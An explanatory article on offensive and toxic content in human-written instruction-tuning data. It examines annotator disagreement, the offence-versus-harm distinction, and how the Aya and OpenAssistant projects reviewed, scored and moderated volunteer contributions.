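# Offensive and toxic content in human-written instruction data, and how far annotators and peer review can filter it

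## What instruction data is, and what counts as toxic or offensive

Instruction data consists of written requests, called prompts, each paired with an answer, called a completion. Developers use it to train a language model to act as an assistant. The model has already learned from a very large body of text and can continue a passage fluently, but it does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers train it further on these pairs, a step called fine-tuning.

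*Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection in 65 languages. Its English sample, a harmless one, pairs the prompt "what does 'to crave' mean?" with the completion "to crave is to really really want something, or to have a deep desire." The edited version tidies the question and expands the answer to several sentences, including a warning that craving can become destructive. One definition is of little use by itself, but from thousands of such pairs the model learns the general pattern of answering questions and writing summaries when asked.

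The people who write the pairs vary by project. Aya had 2,997 volunteers in 119 countries. Singh and colleagues note that the software company Databricks had its own employees write the 15,000 pairs in its Dolly dataset. OpenAI hired contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Researchers call all of these people annotators, whether they write items, edit them or rate them.

Usually someone writes a prompt and completion pair, a second person edits it, others rate the result, and the project releases what passes. Aya released its original pairs, together with edited versions that differed by at least five character changes, for every language with 50 or more contributions. These thresholds remove near-duplicates and languages with few contributions but do not screen for toxic content, so someone has to notice a toxic pair earlier, while editing or rating. An editor can also replace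 a bad completion and keep the prompt, which a keep-or-drop vote does not allow.

### A hostile prompt is not a toxic completion

That choice matters because the two halves of a pair do different work in training. Write *x* for the prompt and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on for the successive words of the completion. Fine-tuning usually adjusts the model to make the sum of log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁) as large as possible, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the next word. The prompt stands only behind the bar, as a condition. The model learns to produce *y* when it meets *x*, and gains nothing from producing *x*. (Some developers train on the words of the prompt too, and then a hostile prompt does add to what the model learns to write.)

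A good training example can contain a vile prompt. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) studies automatic moderation using pairs of a hateful statement and a reply by a human expert. In one pair, the statement claims that Jews are born greedy, and the reply traces the charge to medieval stereotypes and denies that it has anything to do with how Jews handle money. With the statement as prompt and the reply as completion, these pairs would also serve well as instruction data, because users do send such messages and the reply shows the model a decent answer.

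If the reply agreed with the prompt instead, the same training step would make antisemitic text more probable. A toxic completion to a harmless prompt is arguably even worse, since it links abuse to an ordinary request. A reviewer who can only mark the whole pair as toxic will throw out the expert's rebuttal along with the bad examples. Marking the prompt and completion separately avoids this.

### Overt abuse, contested remarks and quoted abuse

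Annotators also need to know what "toxic" covers, and the field has no common definition. Shahi and Majchrzak (2025), in *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity*, reviewed 140 publications and found that datasets define hate speech and related categories differently. Some annotators choose between "hate speech" and "not hate speech", while others have a third label for text that is offensive but not hateful. The safest reading of "toxic" is abusive, hateful or threatening, as the project in question defines it. "Offensive" differs because it depends on who is reading the text.

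Nearly every reader rejects a sentence that refers to a group by a slur and calls for its exclusion from society. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives such a sentence as an example that leaves no room for interpretation. Almost any careful reviewer who sees overt abuse like this will reject it, so the miss rate (the share of unacceptable items that get through) depends mainly on whether someone looks at each item. A second reviewer helps because one person may catch what another skipped.

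"I hate boomers" is harder to classify. Its meaning is plain, as Khurana and colleagues point out, but readers disagree over whether boomers can be targets of hate speech. Singh and colleagues give an example closer to instruction data, a completion that defines the word "woke", which may offend one annotator and not another. Adding reviewers reveals these disagreements but doesn't resolve them, so the project also needs an aggregation rule to turn several ratings into one decision.

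Other items quote abuse for a legitimate task. For example, a prompt that asks whether a comment is hate speech has to include the comment. Philosophers call this mentioning words rather than using them, and a rebuttal also mentions the words it attacks. Gligorić and colleagues found that, across 1,826 pairs of harmful statements and replies, the longest run of text shared by both averaged 3.44 words, so a search for forbidden phrases will often flag the reply as well as the insult. GPT-4, the best model in their 2024 test, wrongly labelled about 9% of the expert replies to hate as hateful, though that model is now several generations old. Reviewers of quoted abuse need to read the whole pair and know the task, since the likely mistake is deleting good data.

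Annotators disagree about some items only because they lack information. Whether a reclaimed slur is hateful depends on who wrote it, so two annotators who guess differently about the writer will label it differently. Telling them who wrote it may resolve the disagreement. Disagreement over "I hate boomers" is different because the annotators aren't missing any facts.

Annotators can disagree on many items. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues had five American annotators judge each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter. The annotators unanimously called 8% of the tweets offensive and 34% inoffensive. They disagreed on the other 58% or so, and split three to two on about half of those. These rates don't represent the wider collection of tweets, because the team used five automatic classifiers to pick equal numbers on which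 the classifiers agreed fully, mostly or barely. In the wider collection, the classifiers had been unanimous on about 92%. Annotators should split far less often on ordinary instruction data, which is full of definitions and recipes.

Programs trained to detect offence also do much worse on the split items. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) reports that in earlier work on these tweets, F1 scores fell from about 0.91 on unanimous tweets to 0.62 on tweets where annotators split three to two. F1 combines the share of offensive items a program finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Part of the drop may come from the labels themselves, since another panel of five could easily have reversed a label decided by one vote.

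### Offence and harm

Offence and harm are different, and an annotation form that asks about "harmful or offensive" text in one question conflates them. The philosopher Joel Feinberg made this distinction in *Offense to Others* (1985), the second volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*. As Simpson (2018) explains in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, Feinberg understands harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests. Offence is an unpleasant state of mind such as disgust, shock, embarrassment or affront. Someone can therefore be harmed without knowing it, whereas offence has to be felt.

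Harm and offence do not always occur together. A courteous completion that gives the wrong dose of a medicine may injure a patient without offending anyone. A blunt account of a religious dispute may offend many readers without setting back anyone's interests. A threat against a named person can do both. Feinberg's category of offence is also very wide. The list in a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare includes irritation and even boredom, so a project that dropped every item that provoked such a reaction in some reader would keep little of its data.

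Feinberg's offense principle holds that preventing serious offence to others is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition, though other reasons may outweigh it. He asks the reader to imagine travelling to an important appointment on a bus where fellow passengers eat vomit or perform sex acts. They injure no one, but they are hard to ignore and the reader cannot reasonably leave. In *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, Simester and von Hirsch (2002) describe how Feinberg weighs such cases. He considers how intense and widespread the offence is and how easily people could avoid it. He balances this against the conduct's importance to the person engaged in it and its value to society, including the value of free expression. He also considers whether the conduct could take place elsewhere.

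The test carries over to instruction data with some changes. Feinberg asked when a state may punish people. Leaving a pair out of a dataset punishes nobody, so a project can do it for weaker reasons. The pair is also easy to avoid, since hardly anyone except annotators and researchers reads it, and they can stop reading. But if the trained model produces similar text for someone who asked about something else, that person is much more like Feinberg's bus passenger, who cannot easily avoid the offense.

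Simester and von Hirsch object that Feinberg's account of offence is too broad because it does not require the offended party to have good reasons. In their example, a man wears a garish orange tie and a stranger complains that such ties get on his nerves. The stranger dislikes the tie but has given no reason to call it offensive. It would be different if the man wore the tie to a St Patrick's Day ball as a deliberate insult, since people have a claim against intentionally demeaning treatment. Simpson worries that regulating offence may make people readier to take it. This is a conjecture about law and society, and it may not apply to an annotation form, which is much narrower in scope than a statute.

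Emily McTernan defends people who take offence. According to a Harvard University handout, she holds that to take offence is to perceive an affront to one's standing. New Books Network's *On Taking Offence* adds that the disposition to take offence can express civic virtue. If she is right, an annotator's offence is sometimes evidence about the text that a reader outside the targeted group might miss. A reviewer can still examine that evidence, as with the complaint about the tie.

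### Why disagreement does not rule out a rule

People differ about what offends them, but some judgements of offensiveness are better than others, because more than the reaction counts for or against them. A contributor to AskPhilosophers recalls a meeting where someone took offence because the speaker said "she" instead of the generic "he". The listener did feel offended, but the contributor thought the feeling was plainly inappropriate. An annotator may overlook the quotation marks around an insult, or may reject a slur against one religion and pass the same slur against another. Both judgements are worse than those of a colleague who reads the item properly and applies one standard.

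This argument has limits, because two attentive readers can both have good reasons for their opposing views of "I hate boomers", and the text may not settle the matter. A project can still adopt a rule, for instance that no completion may demean people for their age or religion, and ask annotators whether an item breaks it, regardless of how they feel about the item. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call this the prescriptive approach, in which annotators apply one belief set out in the guidelines. The descriptive approach instead collects each annotator's own view, as a survey would. They advise projects to choose one approach deliberately and document the choice. A rule doesn't prove that readers who would draw the line elsewhere are wrong, but it lets users of the data know where the project drew it.

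In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) gave half of their annotators a definition of "extremely offensive language": profanity or strongly rude or vulgar language that uses fighting or hurtful words in order to insult a targeted person or group. Differences between world regions were smaller among these annotators, but they did not disappear. The condition about intent is useful because a quotation in a classification task isn't meant to insult anyone.

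### Krippendorff's alpha

To find out how far annotators agree, researchers need a measure that allows for luck. Two people who label almost everything "fine" will agree most of the time without reading a word. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines alpha as

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement that the researcher observes and *D*ₑ is the disagreement to expect if chance alone had assigned the labels. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The measure works for any number of annotators and tolerates gaps, which suits volunteer projects where each person rates a different handful of items.

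Krippendorff's example has two observers, Meg and Owen, and ten items. We can read 1 as "toxic" and 0 as "not toxic". Both give a 1 to one item and a 0 to five others. Of the remaining four, Owen alone gives a 1 to three, and Meg alone gives a 1 to the last.

The annotators disagreed on four of the ten items, so *D*ₒ is 4/10, or 0.4. Together they gave twenty labels, fourteen 0s and six 1s. The chance that two of those labels differ, if drawn at random without replacement, is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442, or 0.095, which means that agreeing on six of the ten items was barely better than chance.

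The correction is more severe when a label is rare, as toxic labels are in most instruction data. Suppose two annotators read 100 pairs and each flags two as toxic, with no overlap. They agree on 96 pairs, but on none of the four that either flagged, which are the only ones that matter to a filter. *D*ₒ is 0.04, *D*ₑ is about 0.039, and alpha is just below zero.

A low alpha shows that annotators disagreed, but not why. They may have been careless, or the question may have been so vague that one person flagged swearing and another only threats. They may also have understood the question and the text in the same way and still held different views. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites Sandri and colleagues (2023), who distinguished sloppy labelling, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found that subjectivity was dominant in offensive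 language.

Different checks identify different causes of disagreement. Careless annotators tend to fail items with an obvious answer and to contradict themselves when they see an item twice. Krippendorff, in *Intercoder Agreement with ATLAS.ti*, calls consistency across repeated items stability. If the question was vague, a clearer one should raise alpha. If annotators really hold different views, they will still disagree after careless annotators are removed and the question is clarified, and often the same people will take the same side each time.

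To check for carelessness, Leonardelli and colleagues mixed in tweets on which three expert linguists had agreed perfectly, and removed the work of anyone who scored below 70% on them. Annotators still split three to two on many tweets. The team read these and found that many were ambiguous without more context, for example because a pronoun referred to an earlier tweet. Others were rhetorical questions or outbursts of anger at nobody in particular. The team attributed the disagreement mostly to genuine differences in how people understood the tweets.

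## Aya: peer review on a platform with no harm flags

The volunteers who built the Aya Dataset checked one another's work, but their annotation platform had no button for marking a pair as toxic. Cohere For AI, Cohere's non-profit research arm, ran the project and released the dataset of 204,114 pairs in February 2024. The team wanted text written by fluent speakers because most instruction data at the time was in English and, as Singh and colleagues explain, machine translations often miss the cultural setting.

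Anyone who could read and write a language could join with a Discord or Google account. Although 2,997 people registered, the data card, a short summary of the dataset, credits 2,007 contributors from 110 countries. Volunteers contributed on five days on average and few stayed for the whole project, so many reviewers must have been fairly new to the task.

### How a pair moved through the platform

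The data card illustrates the format with the prompt "What day is followed by Saturday?" and the completion "Saturday is followed by Sunday." The completion is true but doesn't answer the question, because the day followed by Saturday is Friday. A careful reviewer ought to catch this, so the pair is useful to follow through the process.

A volunteer first types in a prompt and completion, which Singh and colleagues call an original annotation. The pair then enters a queue for re-annotation, where a second volunteer working in the same language gives it a thumbs up or a thumbs down and can rewrite the prompt or the completion. If the pair is already good, the second volunteer just votes thumbs up. In one example, the volunteer should vote thumbs down and change the completion to "Friday is followed by Saturday."

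In the last stage, annotation feedback, another volunteer sees both versions along with the editor's name and rates the edit from 1 to 5. A 1 means much worse than the original, a 3 means no noticeable difference, and a 5, which the "Friday" edit deserves, means much better. Reviewers can leave comments in a text box, and anyone who gives less than a 5 can revise the pair again.

Besides the volunteers' own writing, the re-annotation queue held about a million machine-translated pairs that the team had loaded from existing datasets. Volunteers could also edit items from other collections, so editors had to divide their attention between all of this material and new original entries.

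The guidelines gave four criteria for a good pair:

1. The prompt and completion have no grammatical or spelling mistakes.
2. The prompt gives a clear instruction.
3. The completion answers the prompt correctly, and both are coherent, in full sentences and of reasonable length.
4. In an original pair, the text does not come from another language model.

None of these four criteria is about harm. A volunteer could ask for a joke that demeans an ethnic group, supply one in faultless prose, and meet them all. A reviewer who objected could still vote thumbs down, but people also did that for bad spelling, and votes did not include a reason.

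The guidelines also encouraged editors to add detail to short answers. Completions grew by 25% on average during editing, and those in the volunteers' own pairs grew by 40%. Longer pairs also tended to get higher approval rates, with a correlation of 0.27 between combined length and approval rate. Encouraging length was sensible for a project that wanted a model to write full answers, but it directed reviewers' attention to something other than safety.

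The 1-to-5 scale has a similar limit because it compares an edit with the original. An edit that corrects the spelling of a hateful completion improves it and could fairly receive a 4. The scale applies only to edits, so an original that nobody edits gets no rating on it.

### What the Aya Score rewarded

Volunteers competed on a public leaderboard. At first, an original earned two points and a re-annotation up to three: one for rating the pair, one for editing the prompt and one for editing the completion. Halfway through the project the team introduced the Aya Score, which also took quality into account:

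Score = *w*₁ × *E* + *w*₂ × *C*

where *w*₁ = max(0, *Q* − 3) and *w*₂ = *T*₊ / *T*

*E* is the number of pairs the volunteer edited, and *C* is the number of originals they wrote. *Q* is the average rating, from 1 to 5, that other volunteers gave those edits. *T* is the number of the volunteer's originals that received a vote, and *T*₊ is the number that received a thumbs up. Edits count only if reviewers on average see an improvement, and originals count in proportion to their approval rate.

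For example, a volunteer might have 200 edits, rated 4.2 on average, and 100 originals. Forty of the originals have received votes, 32 of them positive. Then *w*₁ is 1.2 and *w*₂ is 0.8, so the score is (200 × 1.2) + (100 × 0.8) = 320.

Suppose the volunteer now submits a toxic original. If nobody votes on it, the score goes up by 0.8, as it would for any other pair. If someone votes it down, *w*₂ falls to 32/41 and the originals are worth 78.8 points, down from 80, which is the same loss a clumsy pair would cause. Two more originals make up the loss, provided nobody votes them down.

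The formula also gives no credit to a volunteer who reads a pair carefully, votes, and finds nothing to change, whereas the earlier scheme gave a point for the rating. Volunteers who wanted to climb the leaderboard therefore had more reason to write and edit than to review. The team also gave out certificates and project clothing at 500, 1,000 and 5,000 contributions.

The score seems to have worked as a way to get more and longer text. After its introduction, Singh and colleagues saw more original annotations and re-annotations, and markedly longer completions.

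### Where toxic text could pass

The team released all 138,844 originals in the languages that qualified, because the thresholds for inclusion did not depend on votes or ratings. Originals had an average approval rate of about 0.81, so roughly one vote in five was a thumbs down. Most of those votes were probably about problems such as grammar or thin answers, but the team would also have released a pair that someone had voted down for being hateful.

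Editing did not remove the original either. The release contains 43,641 edited versions alongside their originals, so in the example above it would include both the "Sunday" completion and the "Friday" one. If an editor cleaned up an abusive pair, the abusive version would still be there. Edits that changed fewer than five characters were not released, so if an editor deleted only a three-letter insult and the space after it, the release would contain only the version with the insult.

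Even if every released edit was of a different original, only about 31% of originals would have one. The other 95,000 or so may have received a thumbs up and no edit, or may never have had a second reader. The published totals don't separate these two cases.

Some languages had almost no reviewers. In Zulu and Sindhi, a single person did all the writing and editing. In 12 languages, five people or fewer contributed every example. The median language had 15 annotators, and English had the most, with 130. Peer review can still work in a group of five, but much depends on whether they notice the same things. Reviewers could also see the name of the person whose edit they were rating, which may have made criticism awkward in a small community.

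One case gives some evidence of how well the process caught other faults. Singh and colleagues describe a contributor who made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Standard Arabic without structuring them as requests. The person used an extract from a text as the prompt and its continuation as the completion, which is an obvious departure from the format. The case shows that one person could add a great deal of unsuitable material before anyone stopped them. It does not show that volunteers would have missed thousands of slurs, because they would probably react faster to a slur than to a missing instruction.

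### The case that the risk was low

Singh and colleagues accept that, without specific flags for harmful content, malicious users could have submitted unsafe data to the Aya platform. They consider the risk relatively low because people had verified a high proportion of the annotations and peers had reviewed them. They add that in eight months of annotation, nobody reported hateful or toxic speech in the existing datasets, or offensive speech in the new annotations under review. However, they acknowledge that there is "no guarantee that every entry was audited." They also mention research showing that a few poisoned examples can affect instruction tuning.

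The available information about the volunteers supports this view. They were unpaid, and many joined because they wanted AI systems to handle their language properly. Some contributed with their grandparents. The Telugu volunteers deliberately included a traditional form of poetry that chatbots had little information about. People with such motives are unlikely to submit much abusive text.

Volunteers who came across an offensive completion could also have reported it to others on the project. Aya had 84 Language Ambassadors, native speakers who recruited volunteers and helped to resolve problems with the data, although some languages had none. Each language had a Discord channel, and there were weekly meetings for newcomers. Volunteers reviewing an edit could also have reported the problem in the comment box. Any of these took more effort than pressing a button, and volunteers had to think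 of doing it.

The absence of reports from the existing datasets is a little surprising, because one source, the xP3 collection, draws on film and app reviews, where one would expect some abuse. Perhaps the samples that volunteers saw were clean. But volunteers who found an insult in a translated review may also have rewritten the sentence, since that was their task, without reporting it.

### How much zero reports can establish

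If reviewers read *n* pairs chosen at random and find nothing toxic, we can say with 95% confidence that the toxic share of all pairs, *p*, is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. It works because the chance that none of the *n* pairs is toxic is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is close to e^(−*np*) and falls to 5% when *np* is about 3.

This assumes that reviewers report every toxic pair they read. If they report only a share *s*, the chance that a random pair leads to a report is *p* × *s*, and the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *s*). Halving that share doubles the number of toxic pairs that could be present.

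For Aya, *n* is unknown. The 43,641 released edits of originals can serve as an illustrative value, since someone must have read those pairs closely enough to change them. The real number could be higher, because this total leaves out pairs that received a thumbs up with no edit, or lower, because several edits may be of the same original.

| Share of toxic pairs that reviewers report (*s*) | Upper bound on the share of toxic pairs | Upper bound among 138,844 originals |
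|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007% | about 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.014% | about 19 |
| 0.2 | 0.034% | about 48 |
| 0.05 | 0.14% | about 190 |
| 0.01 | 0.69% | about 950 |

These are upper bounds, and the true number could be zero in every row. The rule treats each reviewed pair as an independent draw, but reviewers would have read almost a third of a fixed set. Correcting for this lowers the first figure from 10 to 8 and hardly changes the others. Even 190 toxic originals would be about one in 730, which many developers would consider fairly clean.

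A reporting rate of 0.05 could be realistic even for overt abuse, because a report requires several steps. Suppose reviewers notice 80% of the toxic pairs they open and think half of those are worth reporting. They find out where to report and do so a quarter of the time, and half of those messages reach the people who keep count. Multiplying these rates gives 0.05. The figures are invented, but each is plausible for volunteers on a platform with no flag.

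The calculation also depends on random review, but Aya's volunteers worked in the languages they knew, so a pair's chance of getting a second reader depended heavily on its language. Originals in Zulu or Sindhi had no second contributor, so *n* is effectively zero and the rule gives no bound. In a language where volunteers reviewed 100 originals, the bound is 3% even if they reported everything. The low figure for the whole dataset comes mostly from languages with many reviewers and is weak evidence about the others.

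Toxic pairs may also come in clusters, but the rule is based on them occurring independently, as they might if many volunteers each had an occasional lapse. A malicious user would be more likely to submit a batch in one sitting, in one language. If few people reviewed that language, the entire batch could get through, and the project would still have no reports.

The bound applies best to overt abuse such as slurs and threats. For other offensive text, *p* varies from reader to reader, and a reviewer may report nothing because the text doesn't offend them.

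### Planting known bad items

A project can measure *s* directly by planting toxic pairs in the review queue and counting how many the reviewers report. This estimates how much the whole process misses, whereas Leonardelli and colleagues used their test tweets to remove careless annotators.

Suppose a project plants 100 toxic pairs and reviewers report 60. The estimate of *s* is 0.6, with a 95% interval of about 0.50 to 0.70. If reviewers had found nothing among the real pairs, the bound for Aya's originals would be about 16 toxic pairs, or 19 using the low end of the interval. If they reported only 5 of the 100, *s* would be about 0.05, but the interval would run from roughly 0.016 to 0.11, and using its low end would raise the bound to about 580. A project that suspects a low reporting rate therefore needs to plant several hundred toxic pairs to learn much.

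The planted pairs have to resemble real ones. Fluent speakers should write them in each language, at the usual length, and the project should add them to the queue gradually. They should cover the kinds of text the filter is meant to stop, including politely worded bigotry and abusive answers to ordinary questions, because reviewers may report nearly all the slurs and hardly any of the rest. Some harmless pairs that quote abuse, such as a rebuttal of a hateful claim, would show how often reviewers reject good data. The organisers also need a reliable record of what they planted so they can remove it before releasing the dataset.

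It helps to record separately whether reviewers open, vote down and report each planted pair. On a platform like Aya's, reviewers might vote down 90 of the 100 planted pairs and report only five. The project would then know that its volunteers could recognise toxic text but lacked a convenient way to report it, which a harm flag would provide. If reviewers never opened most of the planted pairs, a flag would make little difference and the project would need more reviewers.

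The method exposes volunteers to abuse written to test reviewers, and people who gave their free time to help their language may resent this. The project should tell them when they join that some items are tests, and let them skip anything they do not want to read. The method is also harder to use in small languages. Someone reviewing only a few dozen pairs would soon notice a run of hateful ones, and a language with only one contributor has no peer review to measure.

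A project that has already released its data can have paid readers check a random sample, judging every pair against a written definition. This avoids both the uneven review and the lack of a harm flag. If they read 3,000 of Aya's originals and found nothing toxic, the upper bound on the toxic share would be 0.1%, or about 140 pairs, provided they missed very little. The sample would need extra pairs from each small language to cover those languages too.

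Nobody appears to have published such an audit of the Aya Dataset, although one may exist. Developers still use the data. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes an open multilingual model whose developers selected Aya's English, French, German, Italian and Spanish pairs.

### Safety measures in the Aya models

*Aya Model* (2024) describes how Cohere For AI trained its own model on the dataset. The team fine-tuned mT5, an older multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, to follow instructions in 101 languages. The volunteers' pairs were a small part of the available training data, so the team repeated them to make up 10% of the 25 million samples in the final mixture. Since only about 199,500 of the pairs were in languages that mT5 covered, each of those pairs, including any toxic ones, would have appeared about 12 or 13 times in training.

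The Aya team also had people filter the templates in another dataset, an expanded version of xP3. A template is the wording that turns an existing dataset into requests and answers. At least two reviewers inspected each one, and a third broke ties. They removed about half of the English templates and 36% of the multilingual ones. This review was much more systematic than the checks on volunteers' pairs, but reviewers removed templates for very short answers, near-duplication, and errors of grammar or structure. Like the volunteers' guidelines, the criteria did not include harm.

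The main safety work instead concerned requests from users with harmful intentions. Human annotators judged the model's answers to 120 such requests in each of English, Arabic and Hindi, and found 89 to 90% of the answers harmful. This is unsurprising, since the model had not yet been trained to refuse.

The team first tried a preamble, text placed before the user's request that instructed the model to check for harmful or offensive content and decline if it found any. With the preamble, an early version of the model refused 88% of harmful requests on average, ranging from 72% to 100% depending on the language. But preambles can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In preliminary tests, this one also raised the probability of toxic text about racial and gender groups by around 19% when the model continued open-ended sentences.

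So the team used the preamble only to produce training data. They gave the early model harmful requests with the preamble, collected its refusals, and paired each refusal with the same request without the preamble. They added these pairs to the fine-tuning data at a weight of 3%. The resulting model, Aya Safe, learned to refuse without a preamble. Human annotators found 4 to 11% of its answers harmful in the same three languages. It lost between 0.2 and 3.2 points on general benchmarks, and annotators noted that its refusals were often repetitive and very apologetic. Cohere Labs' *Aya Datasets* lists a later set of harmful prompts in eight languages, with labels for "global" and "local" harm.

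Toxic pairs in the training data are more likely to make a model write abuse unprompted than to make it help with a crime. The team tested for unprompted abuse by giving the model the first halves of 10,000 harmless sentences, translated from English for the other languages, and sampling 25 continuations of each. Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated the continuations for toxicity. Averaged over 14 languages, there was an 8% chance that at least one of the 25 would be toxic. The figure was the same for Aya Safe, so training the model to refuse made no difference here.

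Both models were less toxic on this test than mT0x, a version of mT5 that the team had fine-tuned only on the expanded xP3. This is mildly reassuring about the volunteers' pairs, since adding them along with other data did not make the model more toxic. In English, though, the Aya model wrote more toxic text than mT0x when the prompt concerned Asian people, White men or Indian men.

Neither result can establish how clean the volunteers' pairs were, because the Aya model was also trained on translated datasets, new templates and answers from Cohere's commercial model, Command. The early Aya model often called itself a Cohere model when it refused a request, so the team thought it had learned some of its refusals from Command. The team trained another model on everything except the volunteers' pairs and compared it with the full model on translation, summarisation, question answering and general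 answer quality. Comparing the toxicity of the same two models' output could have shown whether the volunteers' data made toxic text more or less common.

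## OpenAssistant: harm labels, volunteer votes and moderators

OpenAssistant's volunteers could label messages for hate speech and sexual content, which Aya's platform did not allow, and moderators could delete what the volunteers found. LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets, ran the project to create a free alternative to ChatGPT. Over 13,500 volunteers contributed to the project, which released 161,443 messages in 35 languages in April 2023. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) count 8,576 of these messages as machine-written and the rest as human-written.

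The volunteers wrote whole conversations. In an example from OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, someone asks "Why can't we divide by 0?" and two people write competing answers. Under the second answer, someone playing the user complains that maths is confusing and brings up irrational numbers, and another volunteer replies. The conversation branches, and every answer can serve as a completion, with the messages leading to it as the prompt.

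Of the 66,497 conversation trees in the first release, 52,159 consisted of a single prompt that the project had not yet selected for replies. The 10,968 finished trees contain 92,365 messages, and Köpf and colleagues recommend these trees for most training.

### From first review to deletion

Volunteers reviewed each new prompt before anyone replied to it, and a prompt that failed review ended its conversation tree. The platform's review settings changed during the project. The version listed in an appendix to *OpenAssistant Conversations* required three reviews of each prompt and each reply, with an acceptance threshold of 0.6. If the score is the share of reviewers who accept the message, at least two of the three had to approve.

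Reviewers marked whether each message was spam, which included obvious trolling. If several reviewers said it was, the platform removed the message automatically. Reviewers could also tag a message as hate speech, sexual content, personal information, "not appropriate" or in the wrong language. Tagged messages went to human moderators, who could delete one message or everything a user had posted. Volunteers could also report a message directly, on the platform or on the project's chat server.

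Volunteers far outnumbered moderators, so the moderators needed help deciding whose messages to check. A private leaderboard called the Trollboard ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes their messages had received. Someone who submitted a batch of abusive messages would rise quickly, and a moderator could then read the rest of that person's work. Köpf and colleagues found the Trollboard effective but do not report how many users it identified.

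Two automatic rules supplemented the moderators. The platform deleted a reply that collected more than four red flags, and ended the tree if an initial prompt collected that many. It also halted a tree when more than 25 people declined to reply to the same message. The second rule can catch a prompt that makes people uneasy even if nobody reports it, but people also skip questions because they don't know the answer.

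The joke demeaning an ethnic group, which could have met all of Aya's written criteria, could be removed on OpenAssistant as follows. A volunteer asks for a joke about the group, and the prompt passes review. One person writes the demeaning joke and another writes a harmless one. Three reviewers read the demeaning joke, at least one tags it as hate speech, and a moderator deletes it. The harmless joke stays because it is on a separate branch. If someone had already replied to the demeaning joke with "tell me another", that reply and everything under it would also be deleted.

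When a moderator deletes a message, all the messages below it have to go too, since a reply makes little sense without the message it answers. So if a moderator deletes a bigoted question as hate speech, any calm answer to it is also lost, even though the guidelines told volunteers to stay polite when the user was rude. Aya's editors could rewrite half of a pair, but OpenAssistant's process had no editing stage.

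Reviewers checked follow-up prompts less thoroughly than initial prompts and answers. Under the published settings, they always saw the full set of labels for initial prompts and answers, but for only 10% of follow-up prompts. For the other 90%, the platform required only a shorter set of questions, though volunteers could add labels. This was reasonable because Köpf and colleagues trained their models to produce only the answers. A developer who also trains on the prompt text would need to check the follow-up prompts again.

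### What the labels covered

LAION's *Guidelines* define hate speech as prejudice towards a group that has legal protection in Germany, the UK, the USA or the annotator's own country. Two annotators in different countries can therefore apply the definition correctly and still disagree about a group that only one of their countries protects, although including three countries that apply to everyone makes this less likely. Few volunteers would have known the equality law of all three, and most probably relied on their own sense of what hate speech is.

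The guidelines explain the "not appropriate" tag by asking whether a user's prompt is missing a clear request, although the tag's name suggests offensive material. By that definition, the tag applies to the prompt "bananas" but not to a clearly worded request for a racist poem. Anyone who hadn't read the explanation would have applied the tag differently, so the released labels probably mix both meanings.

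Reviewers rated rudeness and violence on five-point scales instead of tagging them. Köpf and colleagues stored these ratings for later analysis, and unlike the tags, the ratings didn't lead to a moderator's review. An answer that calls the user an idiot is rude but shows no prejudice towards a protected group, so no tag fits it well. Reviewers could still report it, vote it down or call it trolling, but catching such on-topic abuse depended more on their initiative than catching hate speech did.

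The project also told annotators not to judge quality by their personal beliefs, which is close to the prescriptive approach that Röttger and colleagues describe. It asked volunteers to rank competing answers and combined their rankings into one order. Ranking cannot screen out harm, because if every answer is abusive, one of them still comes first.

### Detoxify scores for deleted and retained messages

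To check the moderation, Köpf and colleagues used Detoxify, a free toxicity classifier that Laura Hanu built at the content-moderation company Unitary. It scores text from 0 to 1 for general toxicity and for narrower categories such as threats. It was trained on comments from Wikipedia and the Civil Comments platform, with labels that combine ratings from up to ten annotators, according to Hanu's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*. Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content* reports that some comments had far more raters, up to thousands.

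Those raters called a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might make someone leave a discussion. This is broader than OpenAssistant's definition of hate speech. On Hanu's validation data, the multilingual version of Detoxify had an AUC of about 0.92, so it would score a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one about 92% of the time. Hanu warns that Detoxify is likely to mark a comment that contains swearing as toxic even if the writer is joking or being self-deprecating.

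The check covered messages in English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian, which together make up over 83% of the dataset. Köpf and colleagues left out unfinished trees because moderators might still delete messages from them. That left 71,359 retained messages and 3,422 deleted ones, which had failed review or been removed by moderators. The first two columns of figures below are the averages Köpf and colleagues report. The last column is each average multiplied by the number of messages.

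| Detoxify category | Average score, deleted | Average score, retained | Share of the total score in retained messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 4.625% | 0.988% | 82% |
| Obscene | 1.965% | 0.574% | 86% |
| Threat | 0.411% | 0.102% | 84% |
| Insult | 2.085% | 0.715% | 88% |
| Identity attack | 0.651% | 0.121% | 79% |
| Sexually explicit | 1.39% | 0.177% | 73% |

Deleted messages scored higher than retained ones in every category. The gap was widest for sexually explicit text, where the average score for deleted messages was nearly eight times that for retained ones, and narrowest for insults, at about three times. This may be because the labels included one for sexual content but none for ordinary insults. Köpf and colleagues conclude that the moderation was effective.

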